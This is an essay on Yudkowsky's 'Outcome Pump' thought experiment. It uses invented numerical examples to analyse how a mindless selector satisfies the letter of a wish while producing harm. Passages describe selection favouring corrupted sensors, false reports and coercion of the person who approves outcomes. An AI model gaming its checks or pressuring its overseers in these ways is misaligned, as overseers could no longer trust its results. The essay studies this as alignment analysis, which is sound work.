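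This definition also covers a ball rolling into a valley. *Defining optimization* accepts that consequence but says that agents are the more interesting class. Dovetail, a research group that studies agency, regards an agent as a special type of optimisation process and says that a ball, unlike an agent, isn't "trying". It uses the word *optimiser* only for a particular region to which we can attribute a system's optimisation. In the Outcome Pump, the building and the box form an optimising system, and the box is the optimiser because removing it removes the tendency. We can say this without claiming that the box is trying to do anything.

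### Three examples of an optimisation process

Yudkowsky's generalisation is close to Flint's. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that he preferred to define intelligence as narrowing possible futures rather than achieving goals, because people who hear the word "goal" imagine something that wants. They then ask questions that make sense only for such a thing, such as whether it might realise that its programmers meant to ask for something else. That question has no obvious meaning for an Outcome Pump, which has no mind.

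He also warns against treating his examples as the same process. It annoys him when people call both natural selection and human design "evolutionary", because the two are "almost absolutely different" in several important ways. The table compares both with the Outcome Pump, assuming the device works by replaying time.

| | Human planning | Natural selection | Outcome Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Ideas about what to do | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Whatever differs by chance between runs |
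| Memory | Brains, speech and writing | Genes that survivors pass on | None, because a reset erases the run |
| Foresight | Fallible predictions from a model | None | None, though the test comes after the result |
| Cost of rejecting an option | Usually a little thought | Lives that leave no descendants | A reset, with some risk of a breakdown |

Memory greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose the target is 30 coins all showing heads. The device must toss all 30 in each run and start again if any lands tails, which takes about 1.07 billion runs on average. A process that tosses one coin at a time and keeps each head needs about 60 tosses. A user could get the same saving by making 30 separate wishes, one for each coin, but then the coins already on the table would serve as the memory.

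Keeping partial successes helps only when they can be recognised. Natural selection tends to preserve a change that is useful at the time, even if a different change would have led to something better later. A combination lock gives no sign of progress until the last digit is right. The Outcome Pump is better suited to problems like the lock because it tests the finished run. An outcome that requires things to get worse first takes no more runs than an equally improbable one reached by steady improvement.

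In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a reader called Roko objected to the whole generalisation. He argued that not every mind is an optimisation process and that his own mind did not work in the way Yudkowsky described. His example was a universe with two possible states, A and B, and a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever. No ranking of the two states explains this behaviour, because the program keeps leaving whichever state is ranked higher.

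Another reader, Shane, asked why we couldn't give a high value to alternation itself. Roko replied that if we can assign values to entire histories, every possible system maximises something, because we can always give the highest value to whatever the system did. He is right that calling a system a maximiser then tells us nothing about it. Orseau and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by spreading the initial probability over many possible goals, so a goal invented to fit one history starts with a very low probability.

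Shane also raised the converse objection, that not all optimisation processes deserve to be called minds. Yudkowsky accepted that humans are not expected-utility maximisers and that not all minds are good optimisers, but stood by the general idea. Roko's point counts against using "mind" and "optimisation process" interchangeably. It doesn't affect the Outcome Pump, which needs only Shane's version, because an optimisation process can exist without a mind even if some minds optimise nothing.

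### Does running a future amount to foreseeing it?

The table lists the device as having no foresight, but this is disputable. One reader of the wishes post described the Outcome Pump as having "omniscient levels of consequence-control". A tiny change in temperature in the right place could set off a chain of events ending in an explosion, and only someone who knew every detail of the building could have planned it.

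The case for calling this perfect foresight is strong. An oracle that knew how every possible run would end, and picked one at random using the probabilities from the selection formula, would produce the same outcomes as the device, equally often, so nobody living in the resulting future could tell which of them had produced it.

The oracle and the Outcome Pump still reach their results differently. The oracle has information about the explosion before it happens, while no part of the Outcome Pump contains that information until the mother is in the air and the scanners register her distance. The device detects what has happened and can undo it. This produces the results of foresight up to the moment when the device lets a future stand, but it gives no protection against anything that happens later, whereas a planner with perfect foresight could take the next year into account.

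In Adlam and colleagues' account of deliberation, a person deciding how to get to campus copies a model of the world and tries each option in a copy, because they can't try them all in the world itself. The time machine returns the world to the same starting point for every run, so the device can use the world itself instead of copies of a model.

The same paper cites a proof by Richens and others (2025) that a system can't pursue goals through long tasks in complicated surroundings unless it has, in effect, a model that predicts those surroundings accurately. The Outcome Pump seems to be a counterexample, unless the world it repeats counts as its model. No model could be more accurate, but a model is useful because it stands in for something else. Counting the world as a model of itself would also mean that a sieve has a model of the gravel it sorts.

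The case for foresight is even weaker on the reading in which inconsistent futures never happen, because there are then no earlier attempts that could count as trying options out. On either reading, the objection shows only that the device can be as effective as a planner who knows the building in detail, not that it has that knowledge.

### Selected futures that contain planners

A mindless test can still favour futures in which somebody plans. Suppose the user wants a locked safe to be open within the hour. Random jolts have a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning the dial to the right numbers, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone who knows the combination will visit and open the safe. Both outcomes pass the same test, so the selected future is a million times as likely to involve the visitor as the jolts.

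The jolts require about 40 bits of selection and the visitor about 20, because of what the visitor knows. Outcomes that take many coordinated steps will often require less selection when a planner is involved, since planning is one of the few things that make such outcomes likely. If any planners are within reach, strong selection for a complicated result will tend to involve them.

The planners don't have to share the user's purpose or know about it. A firefighter who carries the mother out wants to save her life and would do so carefully whether or not anyone nearby owned an Outcome Pump, so the result reflects the firefighter's standards as well as the future function. Less reassuringly, one reader suggested that the device might most easily affect a brain, where a small change can have large consequences. The firefighters might decide to come early, or the mother might decide to jump.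 If she jumps because of a selected accident in her brain, her judgement is part of the mechanism and can't serve as a check on it.

The fire shows that selection can reach its target without a planner. The explosion needs gas and a spark, the beam that hits the user needs only to fall, and nobody plans either. The device may rely on somebody's intelligence in the case of the safe, but the fire is enough to show that it doesn't always do so. Cases like the visitor can't be used as further evidence.

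Planners might also appear in a future because the device helped to create them. Yudkowsky raised a version of this possibility in a 2007 comment. A reader called Eric had argued that engineers would develop a real Outcome Pump in stages and make it safe along the way, as they do with other technologies. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough Outcome Pump "can wish more powerful Outcome Pumps into existence", which could then do the same, and that beyond some threshold its power would grow too quickly for trial and error to control. He said this had happened to natural selection when it produced humans.

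"Wish" is misleading here, since the device has no wishes. It would produce a stronger device only if a user specified one, or if a stronger device were a likely enough route to some other specified outcome. The limit on improbable outcomes applies in both cases. Suppose a better Outcome Pump has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being assembled by chance, and the existing pump breaks down once in a million runs. The attempt then succeeds about one time in a million. If engineers can narrow the problem until a random design has a one-in-30,000 chance of passing their tests, the existing pump succeeds about 97% of the time.

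On these figures, the runaway growth that Yudkowsky describes depends on planners, at least at the beginning. His comparison with natural selection is also incomplete. Natural selection keeps earlier improvements, so it could build brains in many small steps, while the Outcome Pump has to reach each new design in one step unless someone saves the intermediate results. But the comparison does show that a process without foresight can produce beings that have it, and those beings can then act on purposes that were never part of the original test.

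## Why would a device that intends nothing do harm?

The explosion at the fire needed no planner, and nothing in the device wanted it. Yudkowsky never sets out his reasoning as a formal argument, but the story supports one with five steps:

1. The device tests a future only on the features that its future function mentions.
2. Many different futures do well on any test short enough for a user to enter.
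3. Some of those futures are terrible by the user's own standards.
4. Nothing else in the device separates the terrible futures from the good ones.
5. The device may therefore select a terrible future. (*This step needs a further premise.*)

A firefighter on the stairs, a fall from a window and an exploding gas main would all move the mother farther from the centre of the burning building. If two of these futures leave her equally far away, they have the same reset probability, even if she is alive in one and dead in the other. The argument fails at step four for a human rescuer. A firefighter hears an equally short request but already has standards that exclude most of the terrible ways to carry it out.

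Step five doesn't justify a warning by itself, because "may" could mean only that a terrible future is possible, which is true without any device. The argument also needs the premise that terrible futures make up a large share of the total once we multiply each future's natural probability by its acceptance probability. They could do so by being common, or by scoring high enough to make up for being rare. The story relies on high scores, since an explosion throws the mother farther than anyone could carry her. Yudkowsky adds that a nuclear weapon would do better still, and that a more powerful genie might fling her out of the Solar System. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and his readers dispute whether a real fire would satisfy the premise.

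The argument also assumes that the future function omits some of the standards by which the user judges results. If it included them all, no terrible future would score well, and step three would be false.

### Malice, misunderstanding and indifference

The device resets nearly every future that fits the future function badly, so whatever is left tends to look like somebody's sly reading of the request. This selection explains the apparent trick, which a folk tale would attribute to a spirit with a grudge.

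A malicious genie has to know what the wisher wants in order to spoil it, and the Outcome Pump has no such knowledge. Suppose two futures leave the mother equally far from the building, one with her safe and the other with her dead, and the safe one is naturally a thousand times as likely. A malicious genie would choose the future in which she dies, while the Outcome Pump would produce the safe one about 999 times in 1,000.

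A genie that misunderstands a wish is still trying to help, so an explanation can correct it. One reader of the wishes post suggested questioning such a genie before letting it act. If its account of the rescue included an explosion, the wisher could object, and if it left out what happened to the mother, the wisher could ask. Another reader objected that a very intelligent genie might use methods nobody could understand. The first replied that the wisher only has to understand the result.

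This advice is sensible for a genie that can talk, but the Outcome Pump has no plan to describe. It also doesn't misread the future function, because it resets time with exactly the probabilities the user set.

That leaves indifference, in the sense that the device has no awareness of the harm it does. A person who is indifferent to a stranger's death, by contrast, knows about the death and doesn't mind. The user can change the result only by changing the future function or the surroundings.

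Readers have argued over whether indifference is as dangerous as malice. One defended the post's pessimism, noting that the Open-Source Wish Project words its wishes for a genie that actively tries to subvert them. Another answered that the Outcome Pump just reruns events until the outcome occurs, and that Yudkowsky's claim that this is as bad as a malicious genie could be false. The second reader is right that the claim needs support. A malicious genie would use any gap in a wish to do harm, whereas a gap in the Pump's future function matters only if the terrible futures it allows are likely enough or score highly enough.

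### Why the wish sounds safe

The user at the fire assumes that "out of the building" means "rescued", a mistake almost anyone would make. Yudkowsky thinks people make it because they don't consider plans they would reject at once. Someone asked to get an old woman out of a burning building might help, or might pretend not to hear, but wouldn't think of blowing up the building. The user imagines stairs, ladders and strong runners, and in all of those cases getting her out also saves her. Yudkowsky thinks the same habit misled some biologists about how animals would limit their breeding.

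A reader described the same habit with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". When people make a request, they silently assume that whatever they don't mention will stay roughly as it was, and demolishing a building violates this assumption much more than moving burning material aside. The reader wanted the device to detect such implied limits, and suggested that the material displaced from the building should weigh about as much as the mother. This would rule out the explosion, but it might also rule out firefighters who break through a wall to reach her.

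The habit rarely causes trouble between people, because the listener usually has it too. The firefighter doesn't think of using explosives either. So a lifetime of asking other people for things gives the user very little practice in spelling out what a request leaves unsaid.

### Patching the wish

After the explosion, it's easy to see what to forbid. Yudkowsky's patch gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future that spreads the building's materials over too large a volume. With that patch in place, the mother instead falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

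The patch reduces the acceptance probability of one group of futures to almost nothing, and dividing by the new total in the selection formula scales up all the others in proportion, not just rescues. Suppose explosions have 90% of the final probability, fatal falls 9% and rescues 1%. If the user forbids explosions, falls rise to 90% and rescues to 10%. A rescue is now ten times as likely, but the mother still probably dies. The patch also rejects nine-tenths of the runs that would have been accepted, so the device needs ten times as many runs and has more chances to break down.

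If the user also forbids fatal falls, only rescues are left in this example, but a real fire has more than three possible endings. One reader concluded that forbidding bad endings one by one works because each ban makes a bad result less likely, but the user can only forbid the endings they know about. Yudkowsky imagines the Open-Source Wish Project's wording of the request, which forbids exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and having a rescue worker remove the body after the fire has burned out. The last could easily happen without a device, and it would still move the mother away from the centre.

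Yudkowsky thinks a list of patches to the wish has no natural end because of how people write it. The user has no stored rule against blowing up a building with a parent inside. The user pictures the explosion, sees that the mother would be dead, and only then rejects it. A patch records this verdict without the reasoning behind it, so it doesn't cover the next case. To cover every case, the wish would have to be an enormous table of the user's judgements on every possible path through time. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by typing in one sum after another, so that it can answer fifteen plus fifteen but needs a separate entry for fifteen plus sixteen.

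Putting the reason for the wish into the wish itself helps protect the mother, but nobody else. One commenter on the post suggested asking for her to outlast the fire "alive, well, and physically accessible to her loved ones". Each of these conditions excludes a great many bad futures, including some the user has never imagined. This is clearly better than a list of prohibitions, provided that the sensors can detect whether she is alive and well. Another reader imagined a dam bursting a few hundred metres upriver. The flood carries her out of the building, possibly alive, and puts out the fire, then wipes out a town ten miles downstream.

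The user could add a condition about the town, and others about whatever else people value. Yudkowsky argues that these values are numerous and don't reduce to a single one such as happiness. Even the manner of the rescue matters. He would rather a giant purple monster seized the mother than have her burn, but he would prefer a firefighter to the monster. A wormhole that dropped her on a desert island would be better than her death but worse than having her home with her family. He therefore concludes that no safe wish is smaller than a whole human morality. In a much later comment, he guessed that describing all such judgements might take tens of thousands of bits, though he was confident only that the number lay between a hundred and a billion.

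Since this conclusion concerns guarantees, a user who would accept good odds could stop much sooner. Legal rules don't guarantee good outcomes either. James Miller, another reader, wrote that first-year law students learn that every clear rule sometimes gives a bad outcome or fails to apply, which is why judges need some discretion. A judge can look at a case the rule's writers never foresaw, and the Outcome Pump's Regret Button gives the user a similar role.

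### The Emergency Regret Button

Every future function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to futures in which the user presses the Emergency Regret Button. The user doesn't have to describe in advance what would be regrettable. They can press the button when an outcome violates any of their standards, including those that nobody could have put into the future function.

In Yudkowsky's story, the user can't remember ever having pressed the button, because the pump almost always discards a future that contains a press. The user therefore never learns from a regretted wish, and could make the same one every week without finding out that it was bad. In *Value is complex and fragile*, a retelling of the story, the button instead rolls back time and the user, who knows what went wrong, tries again with a new wording.

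The button favours futures in which the user can't press it as much as those in which the user is satisfied. Suppose that a press leads to a reset 99.9999% of the time, and that without the button a fatal fall and a gas explosion would be equally likely. After a fall, the user is unhurt and presses the button unless an unrelated accident prevents it, say one time in a million. An explosion leaves the user unable to press the button one time in ten.

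With the button, about two falls in a million stand, one because the user couldn't press it and one because pressing it didn't cause a reset. About one explosion in ten stands. The button has made both disasters rarer compared with a successful rescue, as it should, but it has also made the explosion about 50,000 times as likely as the fall. The user escapes injury and presses the button in only about one in 100,000 of the explosions that stand.

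Given the explosion, something like the falling beam was therefore almost certain to keep the user from pressing the button. A jammed button would have had the same effect, as would the user fainting or learning of the harm only after the device had let the future stand.

### Accepting a future with a password

The Outcome Pump keeps a future unless somebody objects by pressing the Regret Button, so it treats a dead user the same as a contented one. Several readers proposed the reverse, keeping a future only if somebody approves of it.

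A LessWrong user called quinesie described an "Outcome Pump 2.0" that resets time unless someone presses an "Accept Outcome" button within a set period. If a beam flattens the user, nobody presses the button and time resets. One reply pointed out that the device selects for a pressed button, so a building could collapse and drop a brick on the button. Another asked what would happen if the disaster killed the user and destroyed the device. quinesie answered that this depended on how the time machine worked. The user would be fine if the machine reset by default unless it received a message from the future not to, and would die otherwise. Yudkowsky's device seems to be the kind that would let the user die, since a broken time machine can't reset anything.

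One reader of the wishes post thought the whole difficulty came from adding the 3D scanners, because people then struggle to describe the mother's movements in terms the scanners can detect. The reader would have connected the device to a keypad instead. The user would enter a password when satisfied with the outcome, and time would reset if no password was entered.

A password guards against the brick. If falling debris amounts to one random attempt at a six-digit code, it has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and each extra digit makes success ten times less likely. But even a long password doesn't protect against dangers that act through the user, who knows it. The reader mentioned that an odd sort of stroke might make the user type the password while the mother was still inside, or that someone opposed to Outcome Pumps might hold a gun to the user's head. Another reader, who suggested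 a similar scheme, worried that the user's brain might spontaneously change so that the user hated the mother, but thought this much less likely than a proper rescue.

An ordinary mistake is probably a greater danger than either kind of brain accident. If a neighbour wrongly tells the user that the mother left by the back door, the user may enter the password in good faith. The device would favour a future with that false report over one with no news. The user could reduce the risk by resolving to enter the password only after seeing the mother.

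The proposal is also consistent with the claim that a safe wish must contain a whole morality, though it shows that nobody has to write it all down. A password takes only a few keystrokes, but the user types it to report a judgement they have already made by their own standards. Their morality is therefore still part of the test, in their head instead of in the future function.

The test is then only as good as the user's judgement. In the argument about questioning genies, one reader complained that people have no experience of judging miracles, and that relying on their judgement would be like trusting a three-year-old to stay away from a ledge. Another replied that everybody's actions have unforeseen consequences, and that people accept this risk every day. The reply works for harm unrelated to the user's approval, such as a door left open that matters ten years later, because the device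 has no tendency to select it. But the device does tend to select false reports and threats, because they lead to the password, so the reply doesn't work for those.

The reader who proposed the keypad also included a safeguard, a random source that limits how improbable the selected events can be. We can think of it as a generator that occasionally accepts a run regardless of what happened in it. Suppose it does so once in a billion runs, while a rescue followed by the password occurs once in a million and coercion once in 100 million. Ignoring breakdowns, the user gets the rescue about 99% of the time. If no rescue is possible, however, coercion accounts for about 91% of the accepted runs and the generator for the other 9%.

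The user could set the generator to accept one run in a million instead. If no rescue is possible, the result is almost always an ordinary future that nobody selected, and coercion falls to about 1%. But when a rescue is possible, the user gets it only half the time.

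## Would the device blow up the building or bring the fire brigade?

A device that only reruns events should favour the likelier ways of getting the mother out, and firefighters rescue people far more often than explosions throw them from buildings. Thomas Kwa made this objection in the comments on the wishes post. The argument that followed led to two questions on the forum LessWrong in January 2024, including Kwa's *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*

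Kwa thought the post was wrong because Yudkowsky wrote it before anyone had described *quantilisers*. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the things it might ordinarily do, instead of searching for the best one. Kwa thought the Outcome Pump worked in much the same way, and concluded that only wishes with a very low natural probability are unsafe. He added that if an explosion was unlikely to begin with, setting the reset probability as high as 99% would not bring one about.

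The selection formula supports him on that last point. No acceptance probability can exceed 1, so an outcome's final probability is at most its natural probability multiplied by the average number of runs. If the reset probability never exceeds 99%, the device needs at most 100 runs on average. An explosion with a natural probability of one in a million then has a final probability of at most one in 10,000. The same 100-fold limit applies to disasters the user has never thought of.

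### A fire with invented numbers

Suppose the fire can end in four ways, with invented probabilities. Once in 100 runs, someone rescues the mother and takes her 30 metres from the centre of the building. Once in 1,000 runs, she falls from a window and dies five metres from the centre. Once in a million runs, the gas main explodes and throws her 60 metres. In every other run, she stays inside and time resets.

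The table compares three future functions, ignoring breakdowns. The two that depend on distance reach an acceptance probability of 1 at 60 metres.

| Ending | Natural probability | Accept any future with her outside | Acceptance in proportion to distance | Acceptance up tenfold every 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, 30 m | 1 in 100 | 91% | 98% | 1% |
| Fatal fall, 5 m | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
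| Explosion, 60 m | 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.02% | 99% |
| Average number of runs | | 91 | 197 | 990,000 |

The plain test doesn't change the natural odds between the three endings. Acceptance in proportion to distance makes a rescue even more likely, because a fall leaves the mother close to the building. It also doubles the odds of an explosion relative to a rescue, but the explosion was 10,000 times less likely to begin with. If acceptance rises tenfold every five metres, the extra 30 metres multiply the acceptance probability by a million, which makes the explosion 100 times as likely as a rescue. The two would be equally likely if acceptance rose by a factor of about 4.6 every five metres.

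Yudkowsky says only that the reset probability falls as the mother gets farther away, so we don't know how steep the user's function was. He gives figures for only one sliding scale, the money machine's, where a $100 outcome is ten times as likely to be kept as a $10 one, so the chance of keeping an outcome is proportional to the payout. If the user applied the same rule to the mother's distance in metres, the device would produce the rescue about 98% of the time in this fire, provided that it could survive more than three billion runs.

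Breakdowns limit the damage from a steep function. If the machine breaks once in a million runs, the tenfold steps lead to an explosion about half the time, and the machine breaks nearly all the rest of the time. If it breaks once in 10,000 runs, the chance of an explosion is about 1%.

### When nobody is coming

Kwa's objection relies on how often rescues happen in fires generally, but in Yudkowsky's story nobody is close enough to help. If a rescue has a natural probability of one in a billion and the other figures stay the same, the fatal fall has a probability of about 99.9% even under the plain test. If the user rules out falls, the explosion has a probability of about 99.9% instead. Ruling out explosions as well leaves only rescues, but a machine that breaks once in a million runs would break before producing a rescue about 999 times in 1,000.

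The harm therefore depends on how steeply the future function rises and how rare good outcomes are. The user may be able to change both. A phone call to the fire brigade before pressing Enter could raise the chance of a rescue from one in a billion to one in 100, which would help the mother more than most improvements to the wish.

A deadline can make good outcomes rare without the user noticing. Kwa compared two requests that always accept a future if the mother is more than 100 metres away at a set time. The first checks after five seconds and resets every other future with 99.9999% probability. Nobody can carry a person at 20 metres a second, so almost any future that met this deadline would be violent. The second checks after 20 minutes and resets failures with 99.9% probability. Kwa expected this request to save her unless a rescue was already extremely unlikely, in which case she might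 jump and somebody might carry her body away. The 20-minute request also keeps the average number of runs below 1,000, so a one-in-a-million explosion can't become more likely than one in 1,000. Yudkowsky never says when his device measures the distance.

### Whose probabilities?

All these results depend on the natural probabilities, and the readers disagreed about what those are. Kwa started from base rates, which people use to form expectations. His main critic in the thread replied that people's expectations would not affect the device, and that only differences between one run and another would matter.

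Suppose a coin has already landed under a cup when the user makes the wish. The user doesn't know which way up it is and gives heads a probability of one half. But if time resets only to the moment of the wish, the coin starts every run the same way up. Similarly, a fire engine that has already set out is on the road at the start of every run, whether or not the user knows about it. In Yudkowsky's example, the user sets the device before tossing the coin, so the toss can vary between runs. Kwa agreed that the user's expectations were the wrong probabilities to use.

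Yudkowsky's aside about a very powerful device making aliens turn up nearby at just the right moment doesn't fit this account. A reader pointed out that the aliens might have been travelling for a thousand years, so their arrival would surprise the user but not the aliens. The reader concluded that the device is magic and uses the probabilities the user *should* assign given what they have observed. It seems better to treat the aliens as a joke, because a machine that rewinds to the moment of the wish can't start a journey a thousand years before that, and the rest of the story doesn't require it to.

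Another reader suggested that firefighters might have set out five minutes before the wish, after seeing smoke. This works only if nature deletes whole inconsistent histories, including their pasts. The reader noticed that the most likely history may then be one in which nobody ever discovers the device.

### What would differ between runs?

In a deterministic world with a perfect reset, every run would be the same, so a coin that landed tails once would land tails every time. Kwa's critic concluded that the Outcome Pump is impossible in a classical universe, one without quantum chance. A machine that survived the first run would survive all the others, so even a breakdown couldn't end the repetition unless some wear carried over from one run to the next.

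This conclusion assumes that the reset puts every atom back exactly where it was. If one atom ended up slightly out of place, the runs would start to diverge, and how fast they did would matter a great deal. Kwa posed a simplified version of this problem. A box one metre across holds a mole of argon, about 600 billion trillion atoms, at room temperature. If someone moves a single atom by an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre, does that make it impossible to predict which half of the box will hold more gas 20 seconds later?

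By a rough calculation, the paths of the atoms diverge almost immediately. At this density, an argon atom collides about every eight billionths of a second and travels about three thousandths of a millimetre between collisions. That distance is about 10,000 times the width of an atom, so a small error in where two atoms meet grows about 10,000-fold by the next collision. After one collision, the one-angstrom error has become about a thousandth of a millimetre, and the atom misses the one it would have hit and strikes another.

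The larger pattern may still be predictable. One participant in *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* called predicting the balance between the two halves hopeless, and added that an exact figure for how much disturbance matters would require the gas's Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby starting points separate. Another participant thought that waves in the gas might preserve enough structure for a prediction. By the same kind of rough calculation, the longest sound wave that fits in the box would take more than two minutes to fade if the walls absorbed nothing. The second participant may well be right about 20 seconds, even though nobody could predict the path of a single atom for a millionth of a second.

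A burning building has more ways to magnify small differences than a box of still gas. Flames are turbulent, timber cracks, and leaking gas may or may not reach a spark. But none of the readers estimated how far two runs of a fire would diverge in five minutes, and we can't infer that from a figure for argon.

Quantum mechanics could supply variation even after a perfect reset, since on the usual understanding the timing of some events, such as the decay of a particular atom, isn't fixed in advance. One reader designed an Outcome Pump that uses quantum chance instead of a time machine. Sensors and a computer check whether the wish has come true, and if it hasn't, a bomb destroys the Earth and everything around it. Anyone who survives is in a branch of reality where the wish came true, as in Aaronson's anthropic computing. The natural probabilities in this design are the physical weights of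 the branches, which don't depend on what anybody believes.

The other question to come out of the argument, *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?*, was about whether such small events can change large ones, and the test was whether quantum randomness had a 0.1% chance of changing the election result. Steven Byrnes, who sided with Kwa, guessed there was at least a 10% chance that the election would be close enough to be decided by accidents such as the weather on the day. If it were that close, he guessed, a fresh draw of quantum randomness would have at least a 1% chance of changing the result, which makes the overall chance at least 0.1%.

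Byrnes was guessing about differences that build up over nearly five years, whereas the mother has minutes. But a 0.1% chance is large for the Outcome Pump, which would need only about 1,000 runs to find an event that rare. A world can seem almost completely predictable to the people in it and still vary enough for the device to work.

Kwa's objection weakens if five minutes allow much less variation than that. The device would then have to select very strongly to change anything large, and Kwa conceded that the building might explode in that case, though he wasn't sure. His critic suspected that the world is this predictable over a few minutes. He guessed that the result would be close to Yudkowsky's ending, but he distrusted his own reasoning about such improbable events.

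The user could also add variation deliberately. Suppose they roll dice to choose one of 1,000 things to do next, such as throwing a stone at a particular window across the street. If exactly one of these would bring help in time, the natural probability of a rescue is one in 1,000, however little else varies between runs. That makes a rescue a thousand times as likely as the explosion in the invented fire.

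### Gas mains, brains and scanners

Kwa's critic imagined the device moving particles as little as possible from where they would otherwise have been. He thought this would favour an explosion over a fire brigade that came five minutes early. Another reader applied the same rule and thought the device might instead alter someone's brain, so that the firefighters came early or the mother jumped.

The critic doubted this because he guessed that brains have too much redundancy. A reader of the election question made a similar point about computer chips built to withstand radiation, which run three copies of each circuit and follow the majority. If radiation upsets each copy once in a million operations, independently of the others, at least two fail together in about three operations per trillion.

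Someone pointed out to the critic that an explosive leak would need a hole in a gas pipe much larger than a neuron, and that escaping gas is hard to direct. The critic answered that he had in mind something much subtler, such as a little extra heat in exactly the right place.

Neither side had much reason to consider how far particles move. The selection formula weights whole futures by their probability, and several ordinary coincidences can be more probable than one microscopic fluke. Suppose a firefighter would arrive early only after ten coincidences, each with a one-in-four chance, for a combined probability of about one in a million. If the right fluctuation near the gas main has a probability of one in a billion, the early firefighter is nearly 1,000 times as likely, although far more matter has to move. The firefighter still has to start close enough to arrive in time, because a reset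 can't shorten the distance.

One reader suspected that corrupted sensors would be more likely than an explosion. In the invented fire, suppose the scanners wrongly place the mother 60 metres away once in 100,000 runs. Under the plain test, this error accounts for only about 0.1% of accepted futures, because the device usually finds a rescue first. With tenfold steps, the error accounts for about 91%, the explosion for 9% and the rescue for less than 0.1%. In most runs with a false reading, the building doesn't explode and the mother is still inside, no better off than if the user had left the device off.

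A steep function also favours the most extreme errors, since a scanner can report a distance that no explosion could achieve. If the tenfold steps continued up to 100 metres, and the scanners falsely reported that distance once in a trillion runs, the false report would be 100 times as likely as the explosion. (With the failure rates used so far, a breakdown would almost certainly come before either.)

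### A flawed wish or a strange machine?

The same reader doubted the whole parable because of the possibility of corrupted sensors and altered brains. The reader argued that if a machine draws futures from a bizarre and inhuman distribution, bizarre results show that the machine is strange and reveal little about the wish. Kwa's critic accepted this description but thought it was the point of the story, because physics itself is such a distribution.

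With the device off, however, the same natural probabilities produce ordinary fires with ordinary endings. In the invented fire, these probabilities stay the same for all three future functions, yet the explosion's share goes from 0.009% to 99%. That difference comes entirely from the wish. But an equally careless request to a firefighter would probably have done no harm. The fault lies in the combination of the wish and the physics, and the user has more control over the wish.

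Kwa's claim that only very improbable wishes are unsafe isn't quite right either. The mother leaves the building in about 1.1% of natural runs, which isn't especially rare, but a steep function still gives the explosion a 99% probability. And some very improbable wishes are harmless. Twenty coins all landing heads is about as unlikely as the explosion, but in nearly every future where it happens, nothing else unusual does. A small average number of runs guarantees that rare disasters stay rare. When the average is large, they can become likely, but don't always.

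In a note added to the post in May 2024, Yudkowsky says his point concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest full description of them. Kwa's objection doesn't affect that point, since a rescue can be likely even if nobody could write down everything that makes it good. But it does count against the statement that no wish is safe. With the plain test and 91 runs, a disaster with a natural probability of one in a billion can't become more likely than about one in 11 million, even if the wish never mentions it, and most people would accept that risk to save their mother.

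### Do caveats help?

When Yudkowsky's user forbids an explosion, the mother dies in a fall instead. One reader argued that adding more conditions would still help. If the wish also required her to be safe, whole, uninjured, of sound mind and moving slowly, the reader said, each condition would remove bad futures until the good ones were more probable. A rescue by firefighters is much more likely than a nuclear explosion or an alien abduction.

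Suppose each added condition rejects 99% of the remaining bad futures and keeps all the rescues. If the natural chance of a rescue is one in 100, adding one condition to the plain test raises the final chance from 91% to 99.9%. If the natural chance is one in a billion, the bad futures start out about a million times as likely as the rescues. Three conditions bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes them about 100 to 1 in favour of a rescue.

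In the second case, though, only about one run in a billion passes all four conditions, so a machine that breaks once in a million runs will nearly always break first. The conditions mostly replace a harmful success with a failure. Another reader expected people to build similar wish-granting machines, with so many rules against high speeds, dangerous heat and long falls that most wishes fail. Such a machine might not save someone whom a less restricted one would have saved, but it also wouldn't destroy the neighbours' houses.

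Adding more conditions can't rule out an error that satisfies all of them at once. The same scanners check the mother's position, speed and health, so one fault could make them falsely report a complete rescue. If that happens once in ten billion runs and a real rescue happens once in a billion, at least 9% of the accepted futures will contain no rescue.

Conditions about the mother's health also leave the slope of the function unchanged. If the acceptance probability rises tenfold every five metres, the device would still favour futures in which she travelled as far as possible, perhaps in an ambulance to a distant hospital while a nearer one had beds free. The user could avoid this by having the probability stop rising 20 metres from the centre, so that an explosion that threw her farther would not increase it.

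## Has selection without a mind produced unintended results in practice?

The probabilities in the fire example were invented, and nobody can build the machine to check them. But people have often applied a fixed test to unplanned variation and kept whatever passed. Biologists have done this with beetles and hens, engineers with circuits, and programmers with software and the output of language models. Some of the results were unwanted, and others were just what the testers had hoped for.

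The rejected beetles and circuits in these cases really existed and were never undone. In most of the cases, the survivors also left copies for the next round, so small gains could add up, whereas the Outcome Pump begins every run from the same point.

### Beetles selected for small populations

Yudkowsky supports his claim about what people fail to imagine with an experiment on insects. Some biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They expected groups of restrained breeders to outlast groups that ate everything, a process called group selection. According to the wishes post, enforcing group selection for small populations in the laboratory "produced cannibalism, especially of immature females". Yudkowsky attributes the experiment to Michael Wade in an earlier post, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*.

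In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected among populations of a flour beetle species every 37 days by their number of adults. One treatment favoured the largest populations, another favoured the smallest, and a control series had no selection between populations. After nine rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small ones averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

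The control populations shrank too, from over 200 adults to about 50. A beetle that eats its neighbours' young gets a meal and removes some competition, so cannibals can do well even while their population shrinks. Selecting for small populations reinforces this tendency, while selecting for large ones counteracts it. Consistent with this explanation, Goldsby and colleagues say cannibalism rates were higher in the lines selected for small populations and lower in those selected for large ones.

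The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about cannibalism. The part about females is harder to confirm, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Wade's abstract attributes the differences in population size to four traits (fecundity, developmental time, body weight and cannibalism), and neither it nor Goldsby and colleagues mention the sex of the victims.

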